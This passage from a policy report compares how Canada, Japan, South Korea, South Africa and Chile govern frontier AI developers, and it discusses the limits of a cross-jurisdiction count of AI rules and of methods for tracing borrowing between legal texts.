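Critics think the delay was deliberate. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry says companies need time to learn whether the act covers them, and it runs a help desk to help them find out. The confusion does seem to be real. A lawyer told a conference in Seoul in November 2026 that it was unclear who bore which duties, and that people harmed by an AI agent had too few ways to seek redress (김 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

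Korean legislators have also found gaps in the act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, because its sponsors think the present law does too little about them. Another would require companies to set limits on what their AI agents may do. Other bills would loosen the law, for example by dropping the labeling duty when AI only corrects colors or fills in a background.

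Incident reporting is not required either. The closest equivalent is voluntary guidance that asks financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about AI incidents that could threaten the financial system. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice for companies above the computing threshold. Schwab and colleagues thought the notice might close part of the gap.

### Japan's act without penalties

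Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act states principles, sets up a headquarters chaired by the prime minister and requires a national plan. According to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, the act is meant to encourage AI, bans nothing and has no penalties. The government can advise companies and publicly name those that fall short.

In the twenty-jurisdiction count, none of Japan's 25 provisions is binding. Japan has passed an AI law, but it has fewer binding provisions than Canada, which has not passed one.

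But Japanese guidance may be stronger than it looks. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". One set of guidelines, issued in June 2026, has more concrete force because it applies to government purchasing. Companies that sell generative AI to the state must go through check sheets on testing before release and again after a major update to the model. A supplier that refuses can lose the contract.

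This probably applies less to a US frontier developer. A Japanese telecoms company deals with the same ministry for decades and has good reason to keep its favor. A foreign developer that sells mostly to private customers has less to lose, though it may want government contracts. The claim about obedience also rests on one interview, but Schwab and colleagues found something similar in other countries. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites now identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, and banks in the Emirates risk their licenses if they ignore the central bank's guidance.

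### Whether passing a law made the difference

| | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI statute | None | Promotion act, 2025 | Framework act, in force since January 2026 |
| Main duty on the developer of a powerful model | None specific to AI | None in the act; test requirements for sales to government | Manage risks and protect users, above the computing threshold |
| Who checks | Privacy regulators, for personal data | Ministries that buy AI | Ministry of Science and ICT |
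| What follows a failure | Recommendations, or provincial orders | Public naming or a lost contract | Corrective orders and small fines, mostly deferred |

Japan's act gives its government no more legal power over a frontier developer than Canada's government has. South Korea differs from both because its act contains a duty that a ministry can start to enforce when the grace period ends. Canada would first need a statute, and Japan would need a new one.

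Korea has the strongest law on paper, but Canada has more enforcement to show so far. Canada's privacy offices used old statutes to obtain promises with deadlines from OpenAI, while the Korean ministry was putting off most investigations. Haggard and McKinney argue that Washington and Brussels may one day find the working models of AI governance, "the ones with operating experience", in Asia. In 2026 that experience consists largely of advising companies, and it will provide little evidence of compliance until the ministry has investigated some of them.

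Just Security argues for comparing countries by whether law limits the government's own power over AI, rather than by their AI statutes. It prefers Canada to Japan by that measure because a binding federal directive makes Canadian departments assess their automated decision systems, notify the people affected and give reasons. The directive protects people when a computer rejects their benefits claims, for example, but Just Security concedes that it binds only the state, not the companies that build the models.

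South Korea's government now favors older laws to some extent. On 6 November 2026, its national AI strategy committee decided to amend the framework act and other existing statutes before writing new ones, except on defense and security, which the act does not cover, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). This resembles the course Canada and Australia chose, except that South Korea has a general AI act to amend.

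### South Africa's blank and Chile's bill

South Africa is the only jurisdiction where the study confirmed that all four functions are absent. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 before adopting it, and the researchers found no other document that met their test. The policy would have been soft law at most, so South Africans lost no enforceable protection. The country still has a general privacy statute, which the study did not count because it is not about general-purpose AI.

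Chile looks much better, with provisions on three functions, but all of them come from a bill the government introduced in 2024. One expert the researchers consulted said that the government's revised text closely followed the EU's AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and two experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

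South Africa's government formally withdrew its draft, while Chile's left its bill in the legislature, but in practice Chileans have no more right than South Africans to know how a developer tested a model. Outside the EU, only the pending bills in Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess risks, evaluate systems and report incidents.

### What the count leaves out

Schwab and colleagues based their four functions and definitions partly on the EU's AI Act, which they also scored, and this partly explains the EU's high coverage. To limit this effect, they set a lower bar for risk assessment than the EU does. The main patterns remained when they reran the analysis without twelve documents that qualified only by defining generative AI. The bias probably affects the ranking more than the finding that developers have few duties, because a binding duty to test models would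 have counted regardless of its wording. But a country that relied on lawsuits after harm, or on licensing the sale of computing power, could appear to regulate less than it does.

The sample is also not random. The researchers chose jurisdictions with regional spread and their own reading languages in mind, so "sixteen of twenty" is not an estimate for all middle powers. None of them reads Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German to a high standard, so they used machine translation followed by expert review for documents in those languages. The reliance on translation is another reason for caution about Article 30 of the Korean act. A language model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

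The count excludes court rulings, voluntary company commitments, and military and national security rules. The British Columbia judgment on Clearview and Brazil's order against Meta add no provisions because neither is a new rule.

Finally, the count covers only what is written in the texts. It does not show whether companies send the reports that the EU requires, or whether the AI Office reads them. The records of regulators' powers also do not show whether a regulator has the staff to use them.

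### Measuring borrowing in texts

The study also found that, outside South Korea, drafters took up the EU's classification of high-risk uses but not its separate classification of general-purpose models, which is the part of the AI Act aimed at developers. Brazil's Senate bill, which is not law, is a partial exception because it uses the term "systemic risk".

The researchers recorded a link between two documents only if the operative text of one named the other. They found such references in 36 documents, with clusters in the EU, Britain and Singapore. This method would miss most of the borrowing in Australia's withdrawn guardrails, because the department credited foreign laws in footnotes.

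Comparing the content of texts has its own problems. Das and Guha found no clear sign that government AI registers published around the same time were more alike. They tested this by shuffling the adoption dates among the registers many times, but with only sixteen registers, the test might have missed a modest effect.

Their other results show differences that a similarity score can hide. Every register lists a system's name and the organization responsible for it, but only the American and Dutch ones have fields for risks, and only the American one has a field for how people can appeal. The American register has the most fields, 21 of the 23 the researchers looked for. Agencies filled in only about 55 percent of them on average, so another government could copy the template exactly and still publish very little.

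Language models can compare longer documents, but the scores depend on which model is used. Scores from the five models that Semitsu and colleagues used differed most on how to mark AI-generated content, while the human experts mostly agreed with one another. The fifteen headings came from a Japanese map of safety activities based on the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul summit declaration. Documents that draw on either text will tend to look alike under these headings, even if no government copied another. A high score also doesn't show which of two documents came first.

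Full texts offer better clues. Researchers could search for shared errors and oddities in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), a free archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. Even an exact match can have more than one explanation. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as the one in California's SB 53, and Haggard and McKinney note that the Korean decree matches California's rules in some important respects. But a 2023 US executive order had already used that number, so South Korea, or both, could have taken it from there. Only the ministry's drafting records or the officials who wrote the decree could confirm the source of South Korea's threshold.
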